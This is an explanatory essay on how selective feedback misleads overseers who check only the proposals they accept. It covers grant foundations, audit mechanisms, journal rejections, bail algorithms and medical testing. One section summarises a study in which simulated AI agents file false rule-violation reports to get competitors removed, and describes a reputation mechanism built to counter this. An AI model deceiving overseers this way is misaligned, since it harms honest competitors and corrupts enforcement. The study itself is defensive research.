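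Two further experiments encouraged players to take more risks. In one, good beans earned some players 10 points and bad beans lost them only 2, while the stakes were reversed for the others. The first group accepted 73% of the beans and the second 63%. Both groups still learned the bad beans better, but the gap was smaller in the group that accepted more.

The last experiment is the closest to the case of an applicant with a reputation. Its 75 players read a tip, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. These beans then came up 15 times. Players who were falsely told the beans were good tried them, and by the fourth time avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Most players who were falsely warned kept avoiding the beans and never found out that they were good. An overseer who has heard that an applicant is unreliable could make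 the same mistake without any bad experience of its own.

Selective feedback doesn't explain everything that Fazio and colleagues found. Even players who had seen every outcome tended to reject unfamiliar beans that resembled good and bad ones equally. Newcomers who resemble a failed applicant may therefore be at a disadvantage even if the overseer checks everybody.

Other experiments suggest that people fill in the outcomes they don't see. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that selective feedback didn't impair people's performance. They concluded that people reconstruct their experience from what they know about the task, rather than only recording the outcomes they observe. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three further experiments that support the idea that people store an unseen outcome as whatever they thought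 most likely. An overseer who did this would remember the unchecked rejections as failures, and would then mistake any wrong expectations for evidence.

In *Living and Learning*, Elwin (2013) used a recruitment task in which people couldn't find out how suitable the rejected applicants were. She argues that people base their beliefs on the cases they have seen and can't adjust for the selection, even when they did the selecting themselves.

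The effect of missing feedback also depends on the share of good candidates. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared full feedback with feedback only on accepted cases when 20%, 50% or 80% of the cases were good. After 300 learning trials, performance was slightly better with full feedback. When 50% or 80% of the cases were good, people who saw only the outcomes of accepted cases accepted systematically fewer than people with full feedback. When 20% were good, they eventually accepted about as many, but took longer to reach that level. The researchers' simulations suggest that people may be overconfident about decisions on which they get no feedback. On this evidence, an overseer is more likely to become too strict when many of the proposals it reviews are good, which is also when being too strict makes it reject the most good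 proposals.

*The road not taken* reports signs of a lasting bias when people were trying to avoid something unpleasant, but none when they were trying to win money. Unlike players of a game, a foundation can look up statistics on past decisions or hire somebody who understands selection. The experiments make it plausible that an overseer relying on experience will misjudge its proposers, but they don't show by how much.

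### When the record decides who gets checked

Some systems use such a record on purpose. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated AI agents that compete with one another, for example to market products on social media, and may report competitors for breaking the rules. A small language model checks the reports, and the system removes an agent if the check confirms a violation. Some agents file false reports to get rid of competitors, so the researchers gave each reporter a reputation:

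reputation = (2 + confirmed reports) / (3 + confirmed reports + rejected reports)

A new reporter starts with a reputation of 2/3. The system adds up the reputations behind all the reports against an agent and checks that agent only when the total reaches 2/3, so a newcomer can trigger a check alone. After one rejected report, the newcomer's reputation falls to 1/2, and a single report from it is no longer enough to trigger a check. It needs two confirmed reports to get back to 2/3.

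A stricter version punishes rejected reports more heavily, and each one more than the last. If the first rejection counts as three, the reporter's reputation drops to 1/3, and the reporter needs six confirmed reports to recover. Because the checker sometimes makes mistakes, an honest reporter can also lose reputation this way.

The selectivity worked well in simulations. Half of the agents were bad, and Ye and Steinhardt scored five mechanisms by how well they removed bad agents while sparing good ones. The stricter version came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, and in 8 of them it needed less computation than checking every report. But these scores don't count honest reporters who lost their influence, and each simulation lasted only 15 rounds. Where many proposers are dishonest, an overseer may gain more from ignoring those with bad records than it loses through the hot stove effect.

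The danger is greater when an overseer repeatedly rebuilds its entire view of proposers from the cases it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of such retraining can put a model as far from the right one as its settings allow. In their example, borrowers fall into two groups, making up 90% and 10% of the population, and all would repay. The lender's model has a single setting, which can raise the smaller group's scores only by lowering the larger group's. If the lender could see everyone's results, the best setting would treat the groups alike.

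Suppose the lender starts out slightly favouring the smaller group and lends only to its members. All of these borrowers repay, so retraining raises their scores as far as possible. If the setting is capped at 3, the model gives the smaller group a 95% chance of repaying and the larger group 5%. A less crude model could have rated both groups highly, so the example shows an extreme case rather than a typical one.

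Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, each time with 100,000 applicants whose credit scores responded to its decisions. Reusing data from earlier rounds gave almost the same results as using only the latest accepted applicants. The researchers' own method came closest to a model trained on everyone's outcomes. It assumes the worst about rejected applicants, within limits set by similar applicants whom the lender accepted at some point. To set these limits, the lender has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. The researchers point out that the lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, and in one experiment they estimated it from a small group accepted at random.

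An overseer can also lock out good proposers even when all its beliefs are correct. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026) models an administrator who repeatedly decides whether to fund an agency and whether to audit it. The agency is either committed, and always carries out the project, or strategic, and may pocket the money. The administrator knows only the probability that the agency is committed, and learns nothing new by funding it without an audit.

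Suppose a project costs the administrator 1 and is worth 2 if the agency carries it out. Auditing costs 0.2 and catches half of all diversions, and the administrator and the agency value each period 10% less than the one before. In the equilibrium that the paper constructs, the administrator never funds an agency whose probability of being committed is 19% or less. If the probability is 15%, 15 of every 100 such agencies are committed but never get funded, although nobody has found anything wrong with them. The administrator estimates the probability correctly but never learns which agencies are committed.

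Agencies that do get funding pose a different problem. If the probability is between 19% and 90%, the administrator audits every period. The first inspection either exposes a diversion, which ends the funding, or finds the project carried out, which raises the probability to 90%. From then on the administrator audits only some of the time, and the agency knows when. A strategic agency carries out the project when it will be audited and pockets the unaudited advances, about 22% of the total. The administrator learns nothing more about the agency's type from further clean inspections, because both types pass them. The inspections are still useful, since without them the strategic agency would pocket every advance.

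Judging the policy by the projects delivered can also mislead the administrator. If the cost of an audit falls to 0.1, the administrator is better off. But for agencies with an initial probability of 50%, the long-run share of projects carried out falls from 54% to 52%, because more of the strategic agencies fail their first inspection and lose their funding. These results hold only if inspections are exact and nobody else reports on unaudited projects. With independent news about the agency, the administrator would eventually learn its type even after funding stopped.

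### A correct belief can go with a costly policy

The foundation may be acting rationally when it stops checking a proposer after two failures. Of 1,000 proposers whose reliabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 333 fail their first two checks. Their average reliability is 25%, as the foundation believes. About 114 of them would be right more than 30% of the time, but the foundation can't use the files to tell them from the other 219.

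The estimate of 25% is far too low for a proposer who is right 60% of the time, but it is correct on average for all proposers with the same record. An overseer should worry that its belief is mistaken only if the belief differs from that average. The belief behind the rising bar does differ from it, because honest applicants with the same claims don't exaggerate at all. The foundation can correct this belief by discounting the claims properly, without any additional checks.

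Even when the foundation's belief is correct, stopping may not be a good policy. Suppose a check costs 0.3 and a confirmed claim is worth 1, so a check breaks even at a reliability of 0.3. After two failures, the foundation would lose 0.05 on average by checking the next claim. If that claim is the proposer's last, the foundation is right to stop checking.

But if the proposer will keep applying, the third check also helps with later decisions. With probability 0.25 it confirms the claim, which raises the estimate to 0.4, and each later check is then worth 0.1 on average. With n later proposals, the third check is therefore worth at least

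−0.05 + 0.25 × 0.1 × n

This is positive if n is 3 or more. With ten later proposals it is 0.20, so a foundation that stopped after two failures would be giving up money even though its estimate was right. Learning algorithms that explore are based on the same calculation.

The foundation could instead lower its cut-off from 0.3 to 0.2. It would then take four failures in a row to shut out a new proposer, and the share of proposers the foundation loses among those who are right 60% of the time would fall from 20% to under 3%. But it would also check a proposer who was right only 10% of the time at least four times instead of two, at an average loss of 0.2 per check. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off. Slower or less precise learning protects good options that start badly, but it also makes people stay longer with bad ones.

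All these figures assume that the uniform prior is right. If every proposer were right 60% of the time, one who had failed twice would still be right 60% of the time, and the estimate of 25% would be much too low. The foundation could notice that something was wrong, because only 16% of new proposers would fail their first two checks instead of the expected 33%. But it couldn't look up how proposers perform after two failures, because it has never given a proposer with two failures a third check.

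## Whether truthful reporting removes the problems

Defenders of the rule can answer all three objections at once. If proposers know their values exactly and the rule makes them report truthfully, winners deliver what they claim. The overseer can also work out what it loses by rejecting proposals, since it has an honest figure for each one. And all proposers are equally reliable, so the overseer can't misjudge their reputations. Critics accept the theorems but doubt that real proposers, checks and overseers meet the theorems' conditions.

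### Claims that change nothing

In the favoured-agent mechanism, a challenger below the bar loses nothing by lying, but its lies can cost the foundation money. If a challenger worth 0.3 claims 0.9 when the bar is 0.4, the foundation pays 0.08 for a check and then gives the grant to the current programme, which would have received it anyway. If every challenger below the bar did this, the foundation's average payoff would fall from 0.608 to 0.576, less than the 0.587 it could get by always checking the highest claim.

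To fix this, Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that when the overseer catches a lie, it should pick another proposer at random, check that proposer's claim too, and hand over the good if the claim is true. The challenger worth 0.3 now has a reason to report 0.3, in case the overseer catches somebody else lying. But the second check never happens if everybody is honest, so the incentive is weak when the challenger thinks the others are unlikely to lie.

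Under the rule that Erlanson and Kleiner propose for policy decisions, people with weak cases vote yes or no without giving figures. With the earlier made-up numbers for one supporter and one opponent, the supporter would cast such a yes vote a fifth of the time, and the opponent would cast such a no vote two-fifths of the time.

The missing figures do no harm in these models, because the overseer knows the distribution F and uses it to calculate the improvements it missed. An overseer that doesn't know F would have to estimate those improvements from the claims it rejected, and the people who made those claims had the least reason to be accurate.

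Some proposers may be honest for other reasons. Erlanson and Kleiner consider people whose benefit from a policy depends partly on what others know. A supporter with a very weak case may then prefer to abstain, because a yes vote would count for more than the case deserves. Letting people abstain gives the overseer more information without extra checks. An applicant that mainly wants more children to read would have a similar reason to give the foundation an honest low figure.

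### Proposers who don't know their own value

In the foundation's bell-curve example, a check reveals more than the applicants knew, which gives those below the bar a positive reason to exaggerate. Suppose an applicant's honest claim would be 0.8, which the foundation would reject unchecked. If the applicant claims 1.3 instead, the foundation checks the claim, then adopts the programme if its true gain is above zero, which has a 71% chance. The foundation can't treat a gap between claim and result as proof of a lie, because honest claims can also differ from results.

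In *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection*, Khalfan (2023) works out the best rule for a single proposer of this kind. The overseer either ignores claims or sorts them into a high group and a low group. It checks every proposal in the high group and adopts those whose results exceed a threshold slightly above zero. It never checks proposals in the low group but adopts each with a small probability, set so that a proposer on the boundary is indifferent between the two groups.

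To get honest reports, this overseer has to make decisions it would rather not make, about weak and promising proposals alike. It adopts some weak proposals unchecked and checks others that it would rather reject outright. It also checks very promising proposals that it would rather adopt outright, and it rejects a few that the check has shown to be slight improvements. Because it treats all claims within a group alike, proposers only have to say "high" or "low", so the overseer gets no exact figures for judging their reliability.

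The table applies this rule to the foundation's numbers. It shows the net gain per 1,000 proposals at two prices for a check.

| | Check costs 0.2 | Check costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants are honest whatever the rule, and the foundation checks above the best bar | 245 | 86 |
| Applicants claim whatever helps them, and the foundation uses the best rule for that case | 206 | 0 |
| The foundation ignores the claims | 199 | 0 |

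At the lower price, the best rule checks more than 90% of proposals and gives the rest about a 7% chance of being checked. Having the claims is worth only 7 units more than having none. At the higher price, a bar of 1 was right when applicants were honest, but now no way of using the claims breaks even.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a real foundation. They assume that applying costs nothing, and that the foundation can't fine applicants and never deals with the same one twice. But they show how much the case for the rule depends on proposers knowing their own values. Applicants who are both mistaken and self-interested do much more damage than applicants who are only one or the other.

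### Checks that miss lies, and weak penalties

Even a proposer who knows its value exactly may lie without being caught if checks are unreliable. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that when checks are only slightly noisy, a rule close to theirs is still close to optimal. If checks are pure noise, the overseer should give the good to the proposer with the highest average value. They don't resolve what the overseer should do at noise levels in between.

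Erlanson and Kleiner solve one version of it for policy decisions. A check exposes a lie with probability p, and otherwise it simply returns the figure the person reported. Even if the overseer checks a claim every time, a false version of it still succeeds with probability 1 − p whenever a true one would. Weak supporters stay honest only if

highest chance of getting one's way ≤ lowest chance / (1 − p)

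If checks expose 80% of lies, truthful reporting requires that the strongest supporter be at most five times as likely to succeed as the weakest. The favoured-agent mechanism breaks this limit because a challenger below the bar never gets the grant by telling the truth but would get it a fifth of the time by lying. The overseer therefore has to give weak proposers some chance, and may also have to cap the influence of strong ones.

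Unreliable checks also force the overseer to check claims that don't affect the decision. If it checked only decisive claims, people could exaggerate without risk, because a person caught in a decisive lie would get the same outcome as if they had told the truth, and a person who wasn't caught would get a better outcome. Even with the extra checks, honesty is now best only on average, so people have to guess correctly what the others will report.

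Penalties can make up for some of this. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the overseer needs to check only half as often if it can fine a lying proposer as much as the grant is worth to that proposer. For the two reading programmes, this is equivalent to halving the cost of a check to 0.04, which lowers the challenger's bar from 0.40 to 0.28. The foundation then passes over a better challenger 4% of the time instead of 8%. However, a foundation whose applicants make honest mistakes could hardly use such strong penalties.

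Many overseers can take back only part of what they gave. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study an overseer that learns the winner's true value only after handing over a prize. If the winner lied, the overseer can destroy a fixed share of the prize's value to the winner, for instance by cancelling the rest of a grant. If that share is three-quarters, a liar who wins still keeps a quarter, so the weakest applicant will lie unless its chance of winning if it tells the truth is at least a quarter of the strongest applicant's.

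With many applicants, choosing the highest claim fails completely. A weak applicant has almost no chance if it is honest, so it claims the maximum. Slightly stronger applicants then have to do the same, until everybody claims the maximum and the overseer is choosing at random. The best rule is for the overseer to shortlist every applicant above a threshold and a random fraction of those below, then draw the winner by lot.

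If ten applicants have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseer can destroy three-quarters of the prize, the threshold is 2/3. About a quarter of the applicants below the threshold also get onto the shortlist, and an applicant from this group wins a third of the time. The winner is worth 0.67 on average, compared with 0.5 for a random choice and 0.91 for the best of the ten. The overseer would do equally well with three applicants, so having more doesn't help.

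Like Khalfan's lottery, the shortlist lets some weak proposals through only to keep the others truthful. It also shows the overseer how good a random sample of the weak ones is, which a strict bar never does.

### The price of honest reports

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, ask how few checks an overseer needs to get honest reports from everybody. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some students in class. They require that no student can gain by lying and that an honest student never gets less than the true score.

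In their mechanism, anyone may report "no more than the cutoff" and receive a grade equal to the cutoff without a retest. The teacher retests a student who claims more with probability

(claim − cutoff) / (claim + fine)

where the fine is how far below zero a liar's grade can go. With a cutoff of 0.4 and no fine, the teacher retests half of the students who claim 0.8. A liar among them gets 0.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.4, the same as the grade for making no claim.

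Meir and colleagues prove that for any mechanism meeting their requirements, some cutoff mechanism does at least as well on all three of their measures, which are the share of students retested, the average grade inflation and the largest inflation, whatever the distribution of scores. If scores are spread evenly, a cutoff of 0.4 means retesting 23% of the students and inflating grades by 0.08 on average. They also prove that without fines, if some students would score zero, the teacher can eliminate inflation only by retesting everybody.

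A mechanism designed to reveal competence therefore also gives students below its cutoff no reason to report accurately, because they can expect a grade of 0.4 whatever they report. This weakens a version of the mechanism for teachers who don't know the distribution of scores. That version calculates each student's cutoff from the other students' reports, which in theory adds at most 1/n to the average inflation with n students. But the calculation includes reports from students below the cutoff, which may be inaccurate.

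Fines can bring the cutoff down to zero. With a fine of 1, the teacher could retest 31% of the students and give everyone an accurate grade. Getting honest reports from the whole population is therefore feasible if checks are exact, fines are possible, and everyone receives something in proportion to their report. The foundation doesn't meet the last condition, because an applicant either gets a school district or doesn't.

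The cutoff mechanism fails when retests are noisy, because an honest student may have a bad day and pay the fine. Meir and colleagues offer a replacement in which the chance of a retest equals the claim. Students who avoid a retest get their claim plus 1/4, and the others get twice their new score minus 3/4. A student's average grade is then

1/4 + 2 × ability × claim − claim²

where ability is the student's average score. This is highest when the claim equals the ability, so honesty is strictly best at every level. The price is that the teacher retests half of the students if abilities are spread evenly, inflates grades by 1/12 on average, and sometimes has to give an honest student a negative grade.

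A teacher who knows exactly how many students are at each level can get honest reports without any retests. But an overseer who knew the same about its proposals would hardly need the reports to find out how many good ones it had missed.

### When indifferent proposers lie

An equilibrium in which indifferent proposers tell the truth may be only one of several. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that whenever agents could settle into more than one equilibrium, they choose the one that is worst for the overseer. Agents claim to be of some type, and higher types receive higher payments. The overseer commits to an audit rate for each claimed type and fines the liars it catches. There is then always a type below which agents claim to be a higher type and above which they report truthfully.

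In one example, half of the agents are low types and half are high types. Claiming to be low pays an agent 1 and claiming to be high pays 2. The fine for a false claim is 4 and an audit costs the overseer 1. A low agent gains 1 by lying and risks 4, so it is indifferent when the overseer audits exactly 25% of high claims. At that rate, the overseer gets 1.875 per agent if the low agents are honest but only 0.25 if they all lie. At 26%, honesty is strictly better for low agents, so the overseer is sure of 1.87 per agent.

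No audit rate is optimal here, because every rate above 25% is slightly too high and 25% itself is disastrous. Das and colleagues prove that an exact optimum may not exist in general, but they give an algorithm that gets as close to optimal as the overseer likes. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of types.

So an overseer with fines and spare audits can easily remove indifference. In the favoured-agent mechanism, more checks wouldn't help, because a challenger's claim is already certain to be checked and the challenger loses nothing if it fails. The mechanism would need a fine, or something else that leaves a challenger worse off after a failed claim.

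A limited budget makes bad equilibria harder to avoid. Suppose the same overseer has 1,000 agents and can carry out 200 audits. If all the agents are honest, 500 claim the high type, and the overseer can audit 40% of them, which is enough to make lying unprofitable. If all 1,000 claim the high type, it can audit only 20%, and lying is profitable. Das and colleagues show that with 250 audits or fewer, no audit policy can rule out the equilibrium in which everybody claims the high type. With more than 250, the overseer can rule it out by adjusting its audits to the reports, but it has to know how common each type is. When the overseer can buy as many audits as it likes, adjusting them to the reports brings no gain, provided that fines grow no faster than payments.

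### An overseer that never finds a liar

If everything works and all proposers are honest, every check confirms what the overseer already believed. Once a challenger has claimed 0.7, the foundation could save 0.08 by skipping the check. But if challengers expect it to skip checks, they will all claim to be worth 1, and the foundation's average payoff will fall from 0.608 to the 0.5 it could get with no checks.

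In Erlanson and Kleiner's view, their rule depends on commitment mainly because the overseer has to pay for checks even though it never catches anyone. Punishing liars is less of a problem, because the penalty for a decisive lie is just the decision the truth would have led to.

An overseer whose proposers are unsure of their own values has more reason to keep checking, since it learns something from each check. Khalfan compares several degrees of commitment. If the overseer can't commit to anything, claims carry no information and it has to treat all proposers alike. With checks at 0.2, the foundation would then check everyone and still get 199 of the possible 206 units. If it can commit to whom it checks, but not to refusing a programme that turns out slightly better than the default, it loses less than one unit.

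This is a problem for the defenders' answer. Winners deliver exactly what they claim only if proposers know their values exactly, but then the overseer learns nothing from its checks and needs something outside the model to keep it checking, such as a published policy or a legal duty to audit. If the checks keep producing surprising results, the overseer has its own reason to continue, but it can no longer treat an honest claim as the true gain.

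## How many good proposals the rejected pile holds

An overseer that never checks proposals below its bar can't count the improvements it misses. In a few fields, though, people could later learn how rejected items turned out. Some journals publish papers that others rejected, some judges release defendants whom stricter colleagues would jail, and a researcher can read the records that a computer passed over. The results seem to conflict at first. Fewer than 4% of the papers that ecology journals rejected later gained more citations than the typical paper in the journal that rejected them. But a language model that searched job advertisements for remote work missed more than half of the ones that offered it.

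### Two shares of the same pile

The ecology figure is a share of the rejected pile, while the language model's figure is a share of the good items. In the foundation's example, the two shares are 38% and 58%, but they can differ by much more. In the next table, one thing changes at a time. The last column counts only programmes with a true gain above 1, which would all clear the original bar if applicants made no errors.

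| Change to the example | Share of the rejected pile that beats the default | Share of good proposals rejected | Share of gains above 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 58% | 32% |
| More precise claims (error 0.5) | 39% | 63% | 22% |
| Noisier claims (error 2) | 40% | 54% | 40% |
| Bar of 2 instead of 1 | 46% | 85% | 67% |
| Average true gain of −1 instead of 0 | 12% | 67% | 36% |

The foundation in the last row has a default that is hard to beat. Only 12% of the rejected programmes beat it, but they make up two-thirds of all the programmes that do. A defender of the rule could accurately cite the first figure, and a critic the second.

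When applicants' claims are more precise, the foundation rejects a slightly larger share of good proposals, because fewer small improvements clear the bar by luck. Even if applicants made no errors, the foundation would reject every programme with a true gain between 0 and 1, which is 68% of the good ones. Precision mainly keeps the foundation from rejecting large improvements. A count of missed improvements is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless it includes their sizes.

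The number of good proposals in the rejected pile depends most on the height of the bar. Doubling the bar more than doubles the share of large improvements that the foundation rejects.

### Manuscripts that other journals published

Scientific journals have the longest record of rejected work. An editor reads each manuscript first and either rejects it, which is called a desk rejection, or sends it to outside reviewers. As in the rule, a quick first check decides which items get a more thorough one.

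Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. They used later citations as a rough measure of quality. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 came out elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014). Siler and colleagues concluded that editors and reviewers had generally made good decisions, but the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

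A journal that accepts 6% of what it receives will reject most of the best papers unless it is very good at recognising them. If the three journals had drawn their 62 papers by lot, they would have missed all of the top 14 about 41% of the time. If each top paper had been twice as likely to get in as the average paper, the chance would still have been 16%. At five times as likely, it would have been under 1%. Missing all 14 therefore suggests that the editors weren't many times better than a lottery at picking out the most-cited papers, though it doesn't show that they were worse than one. They were good at avoiding weak papers.

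At the same acceptance rate, with 6% of claims let through, the foundation would do much better. Each of its top 14 programmes out of 1,000 would have at least an even chance of passing its screen, so it would reject all 14 less than once in 10,000 times. Either the journals' first screen was much noisier than the foundation's, or the editors were looking for something other than citations. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *BMJ*, gave a reason to suspect the second when she said that a clinical journal may turn down an excellent biotechnology paper simply because it is of little use to the journal's readers.

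The defenders' best evidence is a much larger survey, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018), which asked researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals where else they had submitted their papers. The 10,580 usable answers covered 16,981 submissions. Among papers that moved to a less prominent journal after a rejection, 3.8% gained more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Papers in the most-cited tenth were 23% as likely as ordinary papers to have had a desk rejection and 41% as likely to have had a rejection after review.

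Papers in prominent journals attract citations partly because of where they appear, which puts rejected papers that end up in lesser journals at a disadvantage. Paine and Fox therefore also compared papers within the same journal and year. Previously rejected papers that had moved to a journal of similar standing received 16% fewer citations than the median never-rejected paper there, so the editors who rejected them had apparently noticed a real difference.

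The 3.8% still uses a demanding standard, because it counts a rejection as a mistake only if the paper outdid the journal's median accepted paper. Half of the papers a journal accepts fall below that median, so a rejected paper could be better than many accepted ones and not count. In the foundation's example, 38% of the rejected programmes beat the default, but only about 8% beat the median winner. The journal may therefore have rejected many more papers worth accepting than the 3.8% suggests.

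The survey also covered only papers that some indexed journal had eventually published, and about a quarter of the authors replied. At the five journals whose true rejection rates were available, their answers implied rates only 58% to 71% as high as the true ones. If the rejected papers missing from the survey were mostly weak, as Paine and Fox think likely, the true share of mistakes is below 3.8%.

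Records from single journals give an idea of how many papers such a survey can't reach. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* traced 331 rejected articles and found that 243 (73%) were later published in 84 other journals. Articles rejected after peer review were 1.5 times as likely to be published elsewhere as those the editors rejected without review. The journal's accepted articles averaged 8.1 citations over three years, compared with 5.2 for all submissions, including the unpublished ones.

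A group of rejected papers can have a low average and still include a few very good ones. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* examined papers rejected by a journal of social simulation. Those later published elsewhere averaged 13.7 citations, against 34.4 for the papers the journal had accepted. But the standard deviation among these rejected papers was 28.5, about twice their average, so some of them must have done very well. More than half went to journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's papers) than the first journal, and 38% of those gained more citations than the first journal's own articles from the same year.

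In *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) matched about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals with their citations on Google Scholar. Google Scholar also counts citations of unpublished papers, so rejected papers that were never published stayed in the data. Papers rejected after review gained about 80% more citations on average than papers rejected at the editor's desk. Neither group benefited from the journal's prestige, so the gap shows that the editors' first look was quite informative.

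The same data suggest that the journals undervalued papers by prolific authors. Among papers with similar reviews, those by authors with eight recent publications in leading journals gained two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. Even the desk-rejected papers of prolific authors gained more citations on average than the papers by unpublished authors that editors sent out for review. To test whether well-known authors simply attract undeserved citations, Card and DellaVigna asked economists to compare pairs of papers in their own fields and say how many citations each deserved. The answers favoured prolific authors almost as strongly as the real counts did, with a difference of 2% and a standard error of 5%. The editors and reviewers apparently held prolific authors to a higher bar, perhaps to help newcomers. An overseer with that aim might not regard these rejections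 as mistakes.

A paper that succeeds after a rejection may also have changed in the meantime. Its authors may have used the reviewers' comments or run another experiment, so the journal that published it may not have judged the same paper. Of the manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected, 189 had either changed beyond recognition or disappeared. Similarly, if a foundation turns down an applicant who then rewrites the teaching materials and does well with another funder's money, the foundation's decision could still have been right at the time.

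### Defendants whom only strict judges jail

Courts are a cleaner case in this respect because defendants don't go through rounds of revision. In the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether an algorithm could have made these decisions better. Because bail records have selective labels, the study relied on two facts: cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others.

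Their method is easiest to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose that lenient and strict judges each receive 1,000 defendants:

| | Jailed | Released | Released and then commit a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 100 | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judges | 300 | 700 | 126 |

Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so the two groups should be alike. The strict judges jail 200 more people and prevent 54 more crimes, counting at most one per person. If they jail everyone the lenient judges would have jailed, plus another 200, then 54 of those 200 would have committed a crime if released and 146 would not. We can therefore use the lenient judges' records to estimate what the extra 200 people would have done.

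The comparison with an algorithm starts from the 900 people whom the lenient judges released. The algorithm ranks them by predicted risk, and the researchers treat the riskiest 200 as if they had been jailed too. That brings the number jailed to 300, the same as for the strict judges. If those 200 include 90 of the 180 people who committed crimes, 90 offenders remain among those released, compared with 126 for the strict judges. This step doesn't require assuming that strict judges jail everyone a lenient judge would. It also doesn't require guessing unseen outcomes, because the people it adds to the jailed group were in fact released and their behaviour afterwards is on record.

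If an algorithm would release some of the 100 people whom even the lenient judges jailed, no records show how those people would have behaved. Between 146 and 246 of the strict judges' 300 jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble, and comparing the judges can't narrow that range. Differences in leniency can't help with cases that everybody refuses. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a child abuse hotline where call workers decide which reports deserve a home visit. If no worker ever orders a visit for a certain kind of report, the records can't show how many of those children were in danger.

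In one of the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailings by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The algorithm kept crime constant partly by jailing risky people whom the judges had released, so the second figure measures how badly the judges had ranked defendants, not how many jailed defendants were harmless. Any simulation that swaps people in this way also has to predict how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so it rests on more assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. Judges may also have cared about things that the algorithm didn't predict, though the researchers found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

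Better information doesn't always fix such errors if a person can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When overriding it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have. Most of these judges' overrides added no information, unlike the economics editors' first look at a manuscript.

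Blame may also affect how many harmless people judges jail. A judge who releases someone dangerous may end up in the news, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. For borderline defendants, a recommendation of leniency raised the share of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less risky for judges, who could share responsibility with the algorithm. If so, some of their earlier strictness came from fear of a visible mistake. A foundation has the same reason to set its bar too high if its failed grants attract bad press and its missed opportunities attract none.

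### When the files count the rejected as negatives

Hospitals test only some patients for a given illness, and their records may then count the rest as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists several studies that made this assumption when training models to detect illnesses such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If doctors test one group less often than another, the records make that group look healthier than it is. Women, for example, get fewer tests and diagnoses for heart disease than they should. A model trained on such records may recommend even fewer tests for them.

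Chang and Wiens also draw on 2022 research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who found that doctors' choices about whom to test follow simpler patterns than the illnesses do. A doctor who relies on a few familiar signs will miss patients with an unusual combination of them, who may be just as ill as the patients who get tested. The electrocardiogram study by Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer is consistent with this finding, although not every later heart problem among its untested patients was a missed diagnosis.

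Text is easier to recheck than a patient because it stays the same. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn advertisements, then estimated how much more those jobs paid. The model flagged 2,450 advertisements. Researchers usually validate such labels by reading a sample of the flagged records, which is equivalent to checking only the claims above a bar. The model would have passed this check, because about 95% of its flags were correct.

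Employers could tick a box to mark a job as remote. By that measure, the model missed 2,637 of 4,787 remote jobs, or 55%, but these made up only 8% of the unflagged advertisements. The gap between the two shares is about as large as in the version of the foundation's example with a hard-to-beat default, and for much the same reason, since only 13% of all the jobs were remote.

To estimate how much the errors biased the pay estimate, Farahat and a second reader, a language model, read a sample of advertisements from both piles with the salaries hidden. The first 350 contained 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%. Based on the model's original labels alone, remote jobs seemed to pay about 9% more than similar on-site jobs. Correcting for the errors raised the difference to about 15%.

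The bias depended more on which jobs the model missed than on how many. The model usually caught short advertisements that announced remote work at the top, and often missed long ones that mentioned it once further down. Long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones that the model caught. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but assigned them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. A foundation would have a similar problem if its best applicants were the worst at summarising their results.

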